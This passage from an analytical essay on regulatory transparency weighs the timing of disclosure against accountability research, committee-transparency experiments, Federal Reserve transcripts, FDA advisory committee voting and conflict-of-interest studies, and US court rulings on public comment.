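| 60% | 60 | 60 / 20, so withhold | 60 / 80, so keep | Yes |

Even in the third and fourth rows, where the product comes off the market either way, the late objection costs more because the agency has to pay for the withdrawal.

The table treats critics as equally persuasive at both times, which is often wrong. After a year on the market, they can see what happened to actual users. A critic who had only two days with the briefing documents might have raised the estimated chance of a flaw to 25 percent and failed to persuade the agency. If the later evidence raises it to 70 percent, the agency will withdraw the product. But later evidence also leaves less harm to prevent. If half the product's useful life is over, the remaining harm from a flaw and the remaining benefit of a sound product have both halved, while the loss from withdrawal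 itself may still be 20. The agency should then withdraw the product only if the chance of a flaw is above 60 percent.

Early disclosure also has a drawback if it delays the decision. In the original example, hearing the objection early reduces the agency's expected loss from 40 to 30. If one product in five attracts such an objection, the average reduction is 2 per product, and early disclosure is not worthwhile if the delay adds a greater loss than that. The reduction is smaller if products are easy to withdraw.

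### What accountability does to people who have already decided

The agency in this example is rational and keeps the product on the market only because withdrawal would cost more than it saves. Real officials may also find it hard to think clearly about an objection to a product they have approved. Psychologists have studied this problem in experiments on accountability, which they define as the expectation of having to justify one's views to someone else.

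In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. They promised some participants anonymity. The others expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of this second group knew nothing about the other person's views, while the rest knew that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

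The experimenters also varied whether participants wrote down their thoughts about each issue before or after marking their position on a set of rating scales. Two coders then scored the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who called capital punishment barbaric and couldn't understand why anyone disagreed scored 1. Someone who was torn between wanting to punish disgusting crimes and not wanting to risk executing an innocent person scored 3.

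| Whom participants expected to face | Average complexity, thoughts written before taking a position | Average complexity, thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

When participants expected to face someone whose views they didn't know, those who had not yet taken a position thought in more complex terms. Those who had already taken one thought in simpler terms and spent their effort on reasons why they were right. Anonymous participants scored about the same whether or not they had already taken a position, so the simpler thinking came from having to defend a position rather than from taking one.

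Participants who knew their audience's views tended to shift their own towards them. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, those who wrote their thoughts first averaged 4.80 if they were anonymous, 5.49 if they expected to face a liberal, and 4.37 if they expected to face a conservative. In a later interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock called some shifts of this kind "elastic-band shifts" because people snap back to their old view once the audience has gone.

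All the complexity scores are near the bottom of the scale. Complex thinking is also not necessarily correct, particularly on political questions that have no agreed answer. The participants had held their positions for only a few minutes. Regulators who have signed an approval have far more at stake, which might make them more defensive, but they have colleagues and procedures to check their reasoning.

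All the accountable participants in the experiment knew before they took a position that they would have to defend it, and the most careful thinkers among them expected to meet their audience only afterwards. An agency that must publish its reasons when it announces a decision is in much the same situation. The experiment therefore supports a duty to explain that officials know about from the start, and disclosure after the decision can satisfy that duty. It doesn't directly support disclosure before the decision, which has a different advantage. Officials who try to anticipate every objection will still miss some, and early disclosure lets critics point these out before the officials have a position to defend.

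Other research also found that people need to know early that they will be held accountable. Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises a murder-trial study by Tetlock in which accountability made people less reliant on their preconceptions only if they knew about it before they saw the evidence. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed many such experiments and concluded that accountability encourages self-criticism only under certain conditions. People must learn about it before they form an opinion, and they must not know their audience's views. The audience must care about accuracy, be more interested in how they reasoned than in their answer, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

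Outside critics of a drug meet these conditions only in part. An independent statistician might meet all of them, but a patient group that wants the drug and a short seller who has bet against the company have well-known views and care mainly about the result. If only people like these read the briefing documents, the research gives less reason to expect that publishing them will improve the agency's thinking.

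A later review by the National Academies found the same mixture of effects. In some studies, accountability improved people's probability estimates and made them take contrary evidence more seriously. In others, it made them more defensive and more willing to put more resources into a failing project. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers increased their commitment to a failing policy most when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. Officials who are questioned by a congressional committee about a drug they approved are in an uncomfortably similar position.

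Professionals may also behave differently from the people in most of these experiments. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

The results also suggest that when the FDA posts its documents, an outsider's objection has the best chance of persuading the committee members, who have not yet voted, and the senior officials, who have not yet made their decision. The sponsor committed itself to the drug years earlier, so publication will probably make its case more polished rather than more self-critical. The agency's reviewers have just written a critique, and they may defend it harder once the public has read it.

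### Experts who want to look competent

Economists have built formal models of the candour objection that AEC officials raised in 1956. In these models, experts care about appearing competent, either in addition to being right or instead of it.

Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) considers a single expert whose employer is trying to judge the expert's ability. If the employer can see what the expert does, the expert has a reason to do whatever able experts usually do, even when private information points the other way. Letting the employer see the consequences doesn't create this problem. Gilat Levy's 2007 model applies a similar idea to committees whose members know how able they are but cannot talk before they vote. Fehrler and Hughes write in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2016) that models like Levy's imply openness can reduce the influence of biased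 members but loses some of the members' information.

Fehrler and Hughes built a model in which committee members can talk to each other, and tested it on 132 students in Zurich. In each round, two students formed a committee and a third observed it. A computer chose a blue or a red jar at random, and the committee had to decide which jar it had chosen. Blue was the status quo, so the committee chose red only if both members voted for it.

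Each member received a coloured ball as a clue. Well-informed members, about a quarter of them, got a ball that always matched the jar. The others got one that matched it 55 percent of the time. The members told each other their colours, chatted for 90 seconds, and voted. Their pay depended only on how likely the observer thought they were to be well informed.

The experimenters varied what the observer could see. Under secrecy, the observer saw only the committee's decision. A second version added each member's vote, and the fully open version also let the observer read the discussion as it happened.

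| What the observer saw | Wrong decisions when blue was right | Wrong decisions when red was right | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| The decision and each vote | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| The decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

Full openness encouraged poorly informed members to bluff. Just over half of the members who claimed in the chat to be well informed were lying, compared with less than 1 percent under secrecy. Poorly informed members were also reluctant to change their minds, since a change would reveal that they had been unsure. When a partner who claimed to be well informed had the opposite colour, they always gave way under secrecy, but fewer than half did under full openness.

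Errors rose overall from 27 to 33 percent, a modest increase given that each figure has a standard error of about three points. The change in the type of error is much clearer. Open committees found it harder to agree on red, so they made fewer mistakes when blue was right and about twice as many when red was right.

This trade could appeal to a safety regulator. Suppose red means approving a product and blue keeping it off the market. With the losses from the worked example, 100 for a wrong approval and 50 for a wrong refusal, the two effects nearly cancel, and the average loss per decision is 20.6 under both secrecy and full openness. A regulator that considers a wrong approval more than twice as bad as a wrong refusal would therefore have a lower average loss with an open committee. But this result depends on the rule that both members must agree to approve, and the FDA's committees have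 no such rule.

### Publishing the argument without publishing who made it

The observers in Zurich could not take part, so they had no way to point out a mistake before the vote or supply a fact the committee lacked. Supporters of pre-decision disclosure hope mainly for this kind of help from outsiders. The experiment therefore measures a drawback of watching experts at work but not what outsiders might contribute. It also linked every statement to the person who made it.

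A briefing document works differently because it presents an institution's case. The FDA can publish its evidence and main doubts without revealing which scientist raised which doubt in an internal meeting. The models give little reason to expect advisers to be less candid if their names stay private. This supports the kind of anonymous summary Harold Price proposed in 1956, provided the committee writes it rather than the agency.

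The results in the middle row of the table suggest that publishing votes but not discussions may not solve the problem. This arrangement produced nearly as many errors as full openness, although Fehrler and Hughes had predicted that it would work as well as secrecy because members could still share everything in private. When only their votes were visible, 19 percent of well-informed members misreported their colour to their partner, perhaps so that they alone would vote correctly and look good.

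A group can also have a reputation to protect, even if nobody knows what each member said. Bauke Visser and Otto Swank analysed this problem in 2007, and *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them* (Renes and Visser, 2024) sets out a simplified version. In it, two experts consider a risky project that is worth adopting only if both receive good news about it. Able experts always receive correct news, while less able ones receive news no better than a coin toss. If the two disagree, at least one must be less able.

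Outsiders can't see the news, but they know that members normally adopt a project only when they agree, and that agreement suggests they are able. If half of all experts are able, an outsider who sees the project adopted should think there is a 60 percent chance that each member is able. If the committee rejects the project, that chance falls to about 45 percent. Members who care enough about the difference will sometimes adopt a project they disagree about. They will also express the same confidence in public, whatever they said to each other in private.

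Renes and Visser's own experiment gave the model mixed support. Committees that earned more for a good reputation were no more likely than other committees to adopt the project against the evidence. About half of the members with a reputation to protect made statements that varied with what they had learned, although the model predicted that their statements would carry no information. Outside evaluators also learned considerably more about the members' ability from statements and decisions together than from decisions alone. Published reasons can therefore be informative even if their writers could gain from spin.

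### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Natural experiments are less artificial than laboratory ones, and the best-known one on this subject comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. For years its staff had recorded its meetings and kept transcripts, but most members did not know that a full record survived. In late 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve admitted that the transcripts existed and agreed to publish them after about five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought the discussion was private with what they said once they expected people to read it.

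In 2008, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members of the Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's interest-rate proposals after the Fed decided to publish transcripts of their meetings. This supports the objection that publicity reduces candour, but the reason for the change is uncertain. Fehrler and Hughes point out that other economists used the same data to support a different model of why members behave this way.

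Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to identify the topics that members discussed, and compared new members, who had more of a reputation to build, with experienced ones. According to Fehrler and Hughes, a 2015 version of this study found that discussions became more scripted and that younger members began to talk more like the chairman. The version published in 2018 also found that new members seemed to prepare more thoroughly. After the change, new members' choice of topics had more influence on what others went on to discuss. The three economists took this as a sign that better preparation outweighed conformity.

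All of this evidence concerns disclosure after a decision. The transcripts name every speaker and appear about five years after each meeting, far too late for anyone to contest an interest-rate decision. They show that experts behave differently when they expect the public to read their words under their names, but they cannot establish whether a central bank would make better decisions if it published its staff's analysis a week before voting.

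Compulsory openness may also lead members to hold their honest conversations in private meetings beforehand, as Alan Greenspan worried when he chaired the Federal Reserve. Fehrler and Hughes's model implies that such meetings could reduce errors, because members would share more of what they knew. But outsiders would then be reading the record of a meeting held after the real argument.

### Voting in turn and voting at once at the FDA

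The FDA ran something close to an experiment on its advisory committees when it changed how they vote in mid-2007. Members used to vote aloud one after another, giving their reasons as they voted. Since the change, they have voted simultaneously, at first sometimes by a show of hands and later with electronic buttons, and have explained their votes afterwards.

Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees*, describe the FDA's reasons. The agency was concerned about "momentum", in which members follow the votes they have just heard, perhaps without realising it. It also worried that a member's comments during the vote could change how later members understood the question.

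The votes remained public. Urfalino and Costa found no sign that anyone inside or outside the agency had seriously considered secret ballots, even though these would prevent members from copying each other. They connect this to fears of industry influence. In 2005, ten of the 32 members who voted on Vioxx and two similar painkillers had financial ties to drug companies. With a secret ballot, no one could have checked how those ten voted. Mattozzi and Nakaguma study this trade-off in theory in *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*. According to Renes and Visser, a later laboratory test by Mattozzi and Nakaguma found that the better system depends on how members' ability and bias interact.

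Unanimous votes became much less common after FDA advisory committees switched from voting in turn to voting simultaneously. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) covers 10,466 individual votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. Members were unanimous on 48 percent of questions before the change and 29 percent after it.

The drop could have other causes, such as harder applications in later years. Newham and Midjord therefore used a statistical model that estimates how precise each member's own information is, how cautious the member is, and whether earlier votes affect the member's choice. The simultaneous votes help separate these factors because members voting at the same time can't copy one another. They estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, and that about 9 percent of all votes cast in turn were herd votes, which the member would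 have cast the other way without hearing the earlier votes. Temporary members were more susceptible to herding than regular ones.

Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou offer a different explanation in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. They argue that members who expect to hear each other's votes and reasons have less need to question each other beforehand. They measured how widely the words in each transcript ranged in meaning and found that discussions were more varied after the reform. Members also shared speaking time more equally, and the proportion of questions they addressed to each other by name rose from 8.0 to 9.9 percent. Chan and Markou estimate that the broader discussion accounts for about half of the fall in unanimous votes. The remaining effect of the voting rule is not statistically significant.

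Both explanations may be partly right, but *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* complicates the first. It examined meetings of the FDA's heart-device panel between 1997 and 2005 at which the panel was divided. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, whereas simple herding would have put them in the majority. The pattern also appeared when members voted simultaneously, so hearing others' votes cannot fully explain it.

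It is harder to tell whether the committees also gave better advice. Chan and Markou followed up new drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. Among drugs considered under the old rule, 6 of 70 (8.6 percent) later left the market because of safety or efficacy problems, compared with 5 of 145 (3.4 percent) under the new rule. Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions* quotes Chan as saying that simultaneous decisions are "more than twice as effective", which is too strong for a comparison based on 11 withdrawals. There had also been less time for problems with the newer drugs to emerge, and when Chan and Markou allowed for this, the difference in withdrawals was not statistically significant.

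Chan and Markou's evidence on boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious safety warnings, is better. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, 32.6 percent of those reviewed under the old voting rule later received one, compared with 8.8 percent under the new rule. This difference remained significant after the adjustment for time. Still, all the committees changed their voting rule at the same time, so there is no comparison group. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period. Chan and Markou controlled for the conflicts they could measure, but other changes in drug regulation after the Vioxx scandal may have contributed to the difference.

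The reform is useful evidence about timing because it delayed only when members learned each other's votes and kept the documents and public discussion the same. Chan and Markou summarise the lesson as "share information, but suppress sharing of judgments". Applied to disclosure, this would mean publishing the evidence and arguments early but asking advisers to keep their conclusions to themselves until everyone has voted.

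FDA briefing documents only partly follow this advice, because the agency's critique often makes its reviewers' opinion fairly clear. Newham and Midjord found that favourable votes were about 18 percentage points more common when the FDA's reviewer was positive about the drug than when the reviewer was neutral, and 14 points less common when the reviewer was negative. Committee members may have drawn the same conclusion as the reviewer from the same data, but they read the critique well before they vote, so it could influence them the way an early vote used to.

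### Comments before and after a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires a US federal agency to publish a proposed rule, accept public comments, and explain the final rule when issuing it. An agency may skip the early comments if it has "good cause", for example in an emergency. Judges have had to decide whether an agency that skips them without good cause can make up for it by taking comments later.

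In March 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a list of areas that did not meet national air-quality standards, which exposed factories there to stricter controls. It made the list effective immediately and invited comments afterwards, arguing that the deadlines in the Clean Air Act left it no time to take them first. In *U.S. Steel v. EPA* (1979), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled that this was unlawful. It reasoned that the law lets people comment early because an agency is more likely to consider alternatives seriously at that stage. The appeals court in Washington reached the same conclusion about the list in *New Jersey v. EPA* (1980). The EPA had offered to revise the list if the late comments justified it, but neither court accepted this as a substitute for taking comments beforehand.

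The judges were interpreting a statute rather than relying on psychology, though their view of officials is close to what Tetlock and colleagues found. The Seventh Circuit appeals court disagreed with them and accepted the EPA's argument about its deadlines in a separate case that U.S. Steel also brought in 1979.

The U.S. Supreme Court was more lenient towards late comments in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020). In October 2017, three federal departments had issued interim rules that allowed more employers with religious or moral objections to leave contraception out of their health insurance. The rules took effect at once. The departments then took comments, and in November 2018 they issued almost identical final rules. The Third Circuit appeals court held that the comments had come too late, because the departments had shown no real openness to changing the rules already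 in effect.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that the act requires specific steps, including notice, an opportunity to comment and an explanation, and that the departments had completed all of them before the final rules took effect. He also wrote that courts had no authority to require that officials keep an open mind.

The ruling did not overturn the two EPA decisions. The EPA had issued its list in final form before it took any comments, while the departments had taken comments between the interim rules and the final ones. The Supreme Court also did not decide whether the departments had good cause to issue the interim rules without comments. But the decision makes it easier for an agency to put a rule into force, collect objections, and reissue nearly the same text.

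The Third Circuit's test would have been hard to apply anyway. Officials might leave a rule unchanged because they have stopped considering comments, or because they read every comment carefully and found none persuasive. In the worked example, they might also agree with an objection but keep the rule because it has become too expensive to reverse.

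## What counts of meetings, votes, speakers and delays show

A court can check whether an agency took comments before it acted, but finds it much harder to tell whether the comments made any difference. Researchers have studied that question by counting the votes and speakers at FDA committee meetings and the agency's later decisions, all of which are on record.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

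*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compares the minutes of the 409 meetings that the FDA's human drug committees held from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's later actions. The researchers could match a clear vote with an FDA action in 298 cases, and 262 of the actions (88 percent) agreed with the vote. These cases include votes on new drugs, new uses for existing drugs, and safety measures such as label warnings.

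For new drugs alone, committees voted for approval 149 times and against it 66 times, with four ties. How often the FDA agreed with the committees depends on when agreement is measured.

| When Daval and colleagues checked | FDA had approved the drug after a vote in favour | FDA had not approved the drug after a vote against |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) |
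| 30 November 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

Some drugs that had won the vote were still waiting for approval a year later, and the FDA eventually approved most of them. Companies also kept resubmitting drugs that had lost the vote, sometimes with new evidence, and by late 2022 the FDA had approved a third of all the drugs that had lost. The totals are smaller in the second row because Daval and colleagues left out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug had replaced.

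An earlier study seems to contradict these results. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covered 376 voting meetings on drugs and other medical products from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's advice 22 percent of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. In Daval and colleagues' final count for new drugs, by contrast, the FDA approved the drug after a negative vote in 20 of the 25 disagreements.

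Most of the conflict disappears when both studies use a one-year cut-off, which is how long Zhang and colleagues followed each product. At one year, Daval and colleagues' figures contain 30 mismatches, and in 22 of them (73 percent) the FDA had not approved a drug that the committee supported. The FDA often takes longer than a year to approve a drug its advisers support, and it gives drugs they oppose another chance, so it is not consistently stricter or more lenient than they are.

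Half of the drugs that won both the vote and approval were approved within 74 days. Since transcripts can take 90 days to appear, a critic who wants to quote the discussion may have to wait until the drug is on sale. Approval after a vote against took much longer, with a median of 700 days, but usually came without another public meeting. Of the 26 drugs that had lost a first vote and later won approval by late 2022, six went back to a committee and won a second vote. The FDA approved the other 20 without a second vote.

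The FDA may depart more often from votes about products already on sale. RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*, from a society for regulatory professionals, quotes Zhang as saying that the FDA departed from 13 of 27 votes on safety measures, and that in 12 of the 13 it took no safety action within a year. It departed from about 20 percent of the other votes in the same study. A gap like this would fit the worked example of reversal costs, since restricting a product is more disruptive once doctors are prescribing it. But the numbers are small, and some safety measures may take more than a year. Daval and colleagues allowed more time and found that the FDA had followed 23 of 26 safety votes on drugs.

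### What the members were voting on

To count agreement, a researcher first has to decide what the committee recommended. Gulfo, Briggeman and Gamie (2019), in *Product Approvability Recommendations from FDA Advisory Committees*, complain that the FDA often asks members to vote on something other than approval. They cite a McKinsey study of 281 product-focused meetings from 2001 to 2010, which found that the agency sought a vote on approval at only 85 of them.

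The wording of a question can reverse the result of a vote. In February 1998 a committee considered the antibiotic Synercid for several infections. For infections with a drug-resistant enterococcus, members voted seven to three that the evidence did not show the drug to be safe and effective, then nine to one to recommend approving it for that use. A researcher could score this as a vote for or against the drug, depending on which question they counted.

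Daval and colleagues prioritised questions about approval or the overall balance of benefits and risks. They counted a vote as favourable if the committee supported any use of the drug, but could not systematically check whether the FDA then approved the same use. In some of the 88 percent, the agency may therefore have approved a drug for more patients than the committee supported.

Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025), in *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, searched the cancer committee's transcripts from 2008 to 2022 for signs that yes-or-no votes hid doubt. Members explained 990 of their 1,021 votes, and only 92 of those explanations (9.3 percent) mentioned difficulty deciding, even with borderline remarks counted. One member said it was "51-49 in my head." The most common reasons for difficulty were an unconvincing analysis devised after the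 trial and patients' lack of other treatments.

Members reported difficulty with about 4 percent of votes on whether to approve a drug, 9 percent on whether its benefits outweighed its risks, and 19 percent on whether to keep or withdraw an existing approval. These figures may be too low, because members explained their votes in public just after casting them, and Tetlock and colleagues' findings suggest that people in that position tend to defend their choice. Still, the results support Public Citizen's case for keeping votes, since most members seem able to express their view by voting.

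### Agreement without influence

Some agreement between the FDA and its committees would occur by chance, because committees favour most new drugs and the agency eventually approves most of them. In the late-2022 figures, 147 of 207 votes were favourable and the FDA had approved 162 of the drugs. If the FDA had approved that many without regard to the votes, its decisions would still have matched them about 62 percent of the time. The actual rate for new drugs was 88 percent, which is high enough to show that votes and decisions are closely related.

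But the votes need not have caused the decisions, because committee members and FDA officials look at the same trial results. If each group, working alone, reached the better-supported answer for 94 percent of drugs, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 88.4 percent of drugs and both wrong on 0.4 percent. They would therefore agree on about 89 percent.

The FDA can also influence its committees. Members read the agency's critique before they vote, and the agency chooses which drugs to refer, writes the questions and appoints temporary members for particular meetings. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that temporary members made up half of the voters at 88 meetings on drug approvals and safety measures.

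If the FDA picked temporary members to get the answer it wanted, their majority should match its decisions more often than the permanent members' majority does. The temporary members' majority matched 87.5 percent of the time and the permanent members' 80.7 percent, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The two groups reached different results at 18 meetings, and the FDA sided with the temporary members at 12 of them. When the FDA went against the temporary members, they had wanted the product to be available in 9 of 11 cases, compared with 10 of 17 when it went against the permanent members. Specialists in a disease may be keener than the FDA on new treatments for it, which seems to fit these results better than the FDA choosing agreeable advisers.

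*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough search for evidence of influence. It found 15 empirical studies, of which only one was designed to estimate the effect of committee votes. That study, by Lavertu and Weimer (2011), used data from 1997 to 2006 and modelled both the FDA's choice to consult a committee and its final decision. A larger proportion of favourable votes made approval more likely and made it come sooner.

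This is better evidence than a simple count of agreement, but it is not conclusive, because a drug with strong trial results will win more votes and also be easier to approve. A statistical model can only partly adjust for the strength of those results. Lavertu and Weimer also found that consulting a committee did not lengthen the FDA's review of drugs, which weakens the objection that public meetings make patients wait.

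### Who speaks at the open public hearing

Most people who speak at the open public hearing support the drug. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings* summarises a 2025 study by Leah Rand and colleagues of 161 meetings held from 2015 to 2023. Members of the public gave 1,481 testimonies, and 82 percent of these favoured approval. Patients and their families gave 48 percent of the testimonies and clinicians gave 21 percent. Among patients and relatives with personal experience of the drug, often from a clinical trial, support was 99 percent.

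The main exception was public health advocates who did not represent a particular disease, from groups such as Public Citizen. They gave 13 percent of the testimonies, and 72 percent of those did not support approval. These figures imply that an average meeting had about nine speakers, of whom fewer than two did not support the drug, and that public health advocates gave about half of the unsupportive testimony. Criticism at the hearings therefore depends heavily on a few organisations that can read briefing documents at short notice.

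In the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?*, Rand asks whether there are patients with bad experiences whom the committees never hear from. There probably are, because a patient who did well in a trial has good reason to attend and the sponsor has good reason to pay for the trip, while someone who stopped taking the drug because of side effects may not know about the meeting.

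Speakers disclosed a conflict of interest in 43 percent of cases, typically financial support from a drug company to them or their organisation. Most conflicts among patients and relatives were payments for travel, which are a much weaker reason to doubt someone's testimony than regular consulting fees. Speakers with a conflict were 11 percent more likely than others to support the drug.

Earlier studies found a larger difference. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a systematic review of 18 studies, reports odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1 for favourable testimony by speakers with financial conflicts. With an odds ratio of 3, for example, if 75 percent of speakers without conflicts supported a drug, 90 percent of those with conflicts would. The money affects which opinions the committee hears even if it changed no one's opinion, because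 companies can choose to support people who already like their drug.

Zhang and colleagues found no association between what public speakers said and whether the FDA departed from the committee's advice. Speakers could still have an effect, because a speaker who persuaded both the committee and the agency would not cause them to disagree.

### Conflicts of interest on the committees

An outsider might also want to challenge the choice of committee members. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well the public can follow how members are chosen. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) focuses on 17 meetings that the committees reviewing opioid painkillers held between June 2018 and May 2025.

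The FDA issued 496 invitations to members for these meetings, and conflicts led to 15 recusals. It gave one member a waiver for a financial conflict, shares worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two competing companies. It also authorised members to take part seven times when their interests or relationships might have made them appear partial. GAO found the results comparable to those of the other committees it reviewed.

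These numbers are low, but the public has little basis for judging whether they should be higher. The law requires the FDA to disclose financial waivers at least 15 days before a meeting. The agency does not publish similar details of the other authorisations, and its officials say government ethics rules generally forbid doing so. In 2019 it withdrew its guidance on how it identifies financial conflicts. By March 2026 it had not published a replacement, more than 13 years after Congress required new guidance. The health department accepted GAO's recommendation to explain the current method in the meantime.

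The rules are looser still for people who speak at the open public hearing. The FDA encourages them to disclose financial ties but does not require it. At the 17 opioid meetings, speakers addressed conflicts of interest in 109 of 137 presentations, and in most of those they reported none.

FDA advisory committees also include patient and consumer representatives, who are supposed to bring a public perspective. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers the outside roles of the representatives at 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 percent of the meetings, at least one representative was actively involved in an advocacy group that received drug company money. At 11 percent of the meetings, the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review, and members often did not mention the connection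 at the meeting.

It is unclear how much such ties affect the advice. The 2026 systematic review found mixed evidence on whether committee members' conflicts influence their votes, and Kanter and Mankowitz did not study votes. For the FDA's critics, the secrecy is a problem even if the ties have no effect. Critics can read the agency's case against a drug two days before the meeting, but they may never learn who funds the organisations its advisers help to run.

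### Whether the documents contain news

Briefing documents help critics only if they contain information critics did not already have. Share prices offer a rough test of this. Investors closely study public information about experimental drugs, so a company's shares should move little when the FDA posts documents that only repeat it.

Some share prices have moved sharply after the FDA released documents. Biogen's shares rose 44 percent after the agency posted favourable documents about the company's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab on 4 November 2020, according to Citeline's *Outlook For Biogen's Aducanumab Brightens Based On FDA Clues*. BioPharma Dive put the gain that morning at almost $17 billion. Shares in the Australian company Mesoblast fell more than 30 percent when the FDA released documents about the company's treatment for a transplant complication, according to BioWorld's *Mesoblast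 sees stock tumble 31% ahead of FDA adcom meeting*.

Investors can learn from the documents and still misjudge how the committee will vote. An analyst told Osborne, a BioWorld journalist, that United Therapeutics shares fell about 27 percent just before a meeting, after the FDA had criticised the company's treatment for high blood pressure in the lungs. The committee then voted for the drug, and the shares rose 59 percent.

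Even a day's notice can be valuable. In September 2005 the FDA accidentally posted its documents on the cancer drug Revlimid on a Monday instead of the Tuesday before the meeting. According to BioCentury's *Ebb & Flow* (2005), investors who noticed the mistake made easy profits that afternoon.

Journalists write about the dramatic cases, so these examples cannot show what usually happens. In a more systematic study, funded by the FDA, Golec and Vernon (2009) examined 12 companies whose products went before committees in 2006 (*What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*). Over the three trading days centred on the vote, the average abnormal return, meaning the part of a share's movement that the general market does not explain, was a loss of 2.5 percent.

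A single company that lost 38 percent accounts for that result, and without it the average is a gain of 0.8 percent. An average is also a poor measure of news because good and bad surprises cancel out. The median movement, ignoring direction, was 1.6 percent, which suggests that investors learned little from most of these meetings and documents. But important news about one drug may hardly affect a large company with many products. In 2006 the FDA generally posted its documents at least 24 hours before a meeting, so the three days usually included both the posting and the vote, and Golec and Vernon could not separate their effects.

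Golec later worked with Zekun Wu and Paul Borochin to study options, which let traders bet on a future share price. *Informed Options Trading Before FDA Approves Drugs May Be Growing Problem* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) presents their results for 319 meetings up to 2017. The files' creation dates showed that the sponsor and the FDA usually created their documents about a month before the meeting, but the public got them only the day before.

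Options trading was unusually heavy before about 32 percent of the meetings, and the direction of the bets predicted how the committee would vote. Trading also increased, though by less, around the dates when the documents were still private, and the increase was larger for the FDA's document than for the sponsor's. This fits the idea that the agency's critique contains more news than the company's case, much of which the company has already announced. Some traders may have had inside information, though others could have made good predictions from published trial results.

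An older study, *Biotechnology stock prices before public announcements* (2000), found less sign of leaks. It compared share prices for 49 products that went before FDA panels between 1990 and 1998. From 120 to three days before the result, prices rose 27 percent for products that succeeded and 13 percent for those that failed. The difference was not statistically significant in such a small sample.

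None of these studies measured the size of price movements on the day of posting across several hundred meetings, which would be the right test. The existing evidence suggests that briefing documents probably contain important news sometimes, but often do not. The large movements show that some outsiders can make sense of the documents within hours. However, an investor only has to guess how the vote will go, while a critic has to find a particular flaw and explain it to the committee.

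### Fewer meetings

All the FDA figures concern a procedure that the agency uses less and less. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings of its drug committees in 2012 and 18 a year in 2020 and 2021. They cite an earlier study which found that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone before a committee fell from 55 percent in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021.

The decline appears to have continued. Public Citizen counted only 11 meetings by early November 2025, though its count includes committees on other products as well as drugs, so it is not exactly comparable with the earlier series. During that period, the FDA turned against holding panels on individual drugs. Rand told the Harvard Gazette that the agency had cancelled nearly all its meetings under the current administration.

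Daval and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the earlier decline, including the work of preparing for meetings and the FDA being more selective about which drugs it sent to committees. The pandemic is a weak explanation because the FDA could hold meetings online. The rate at which the agency agreed with its committees stayed roughly the same, although one might expect more disagreement if it had kept them only for the most difficult drugs.

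This decline matters more for contestability than anything in the voting figures, because critics of the other 94 percent of new drugs in 2021 had no briefing documents to read and no hearing to speak at before approval.

### What ACRS reviews add in time and money

The reactor committee has no equivalent of the FDA's long series of votes, but it keeps count of its recommendations. In its report for fiscal year 2023, cited by Bowen and colleagues, the committee said that the NRC had adopted or would adopt about 85 percent of that year's recommendations in full and the rest in part.

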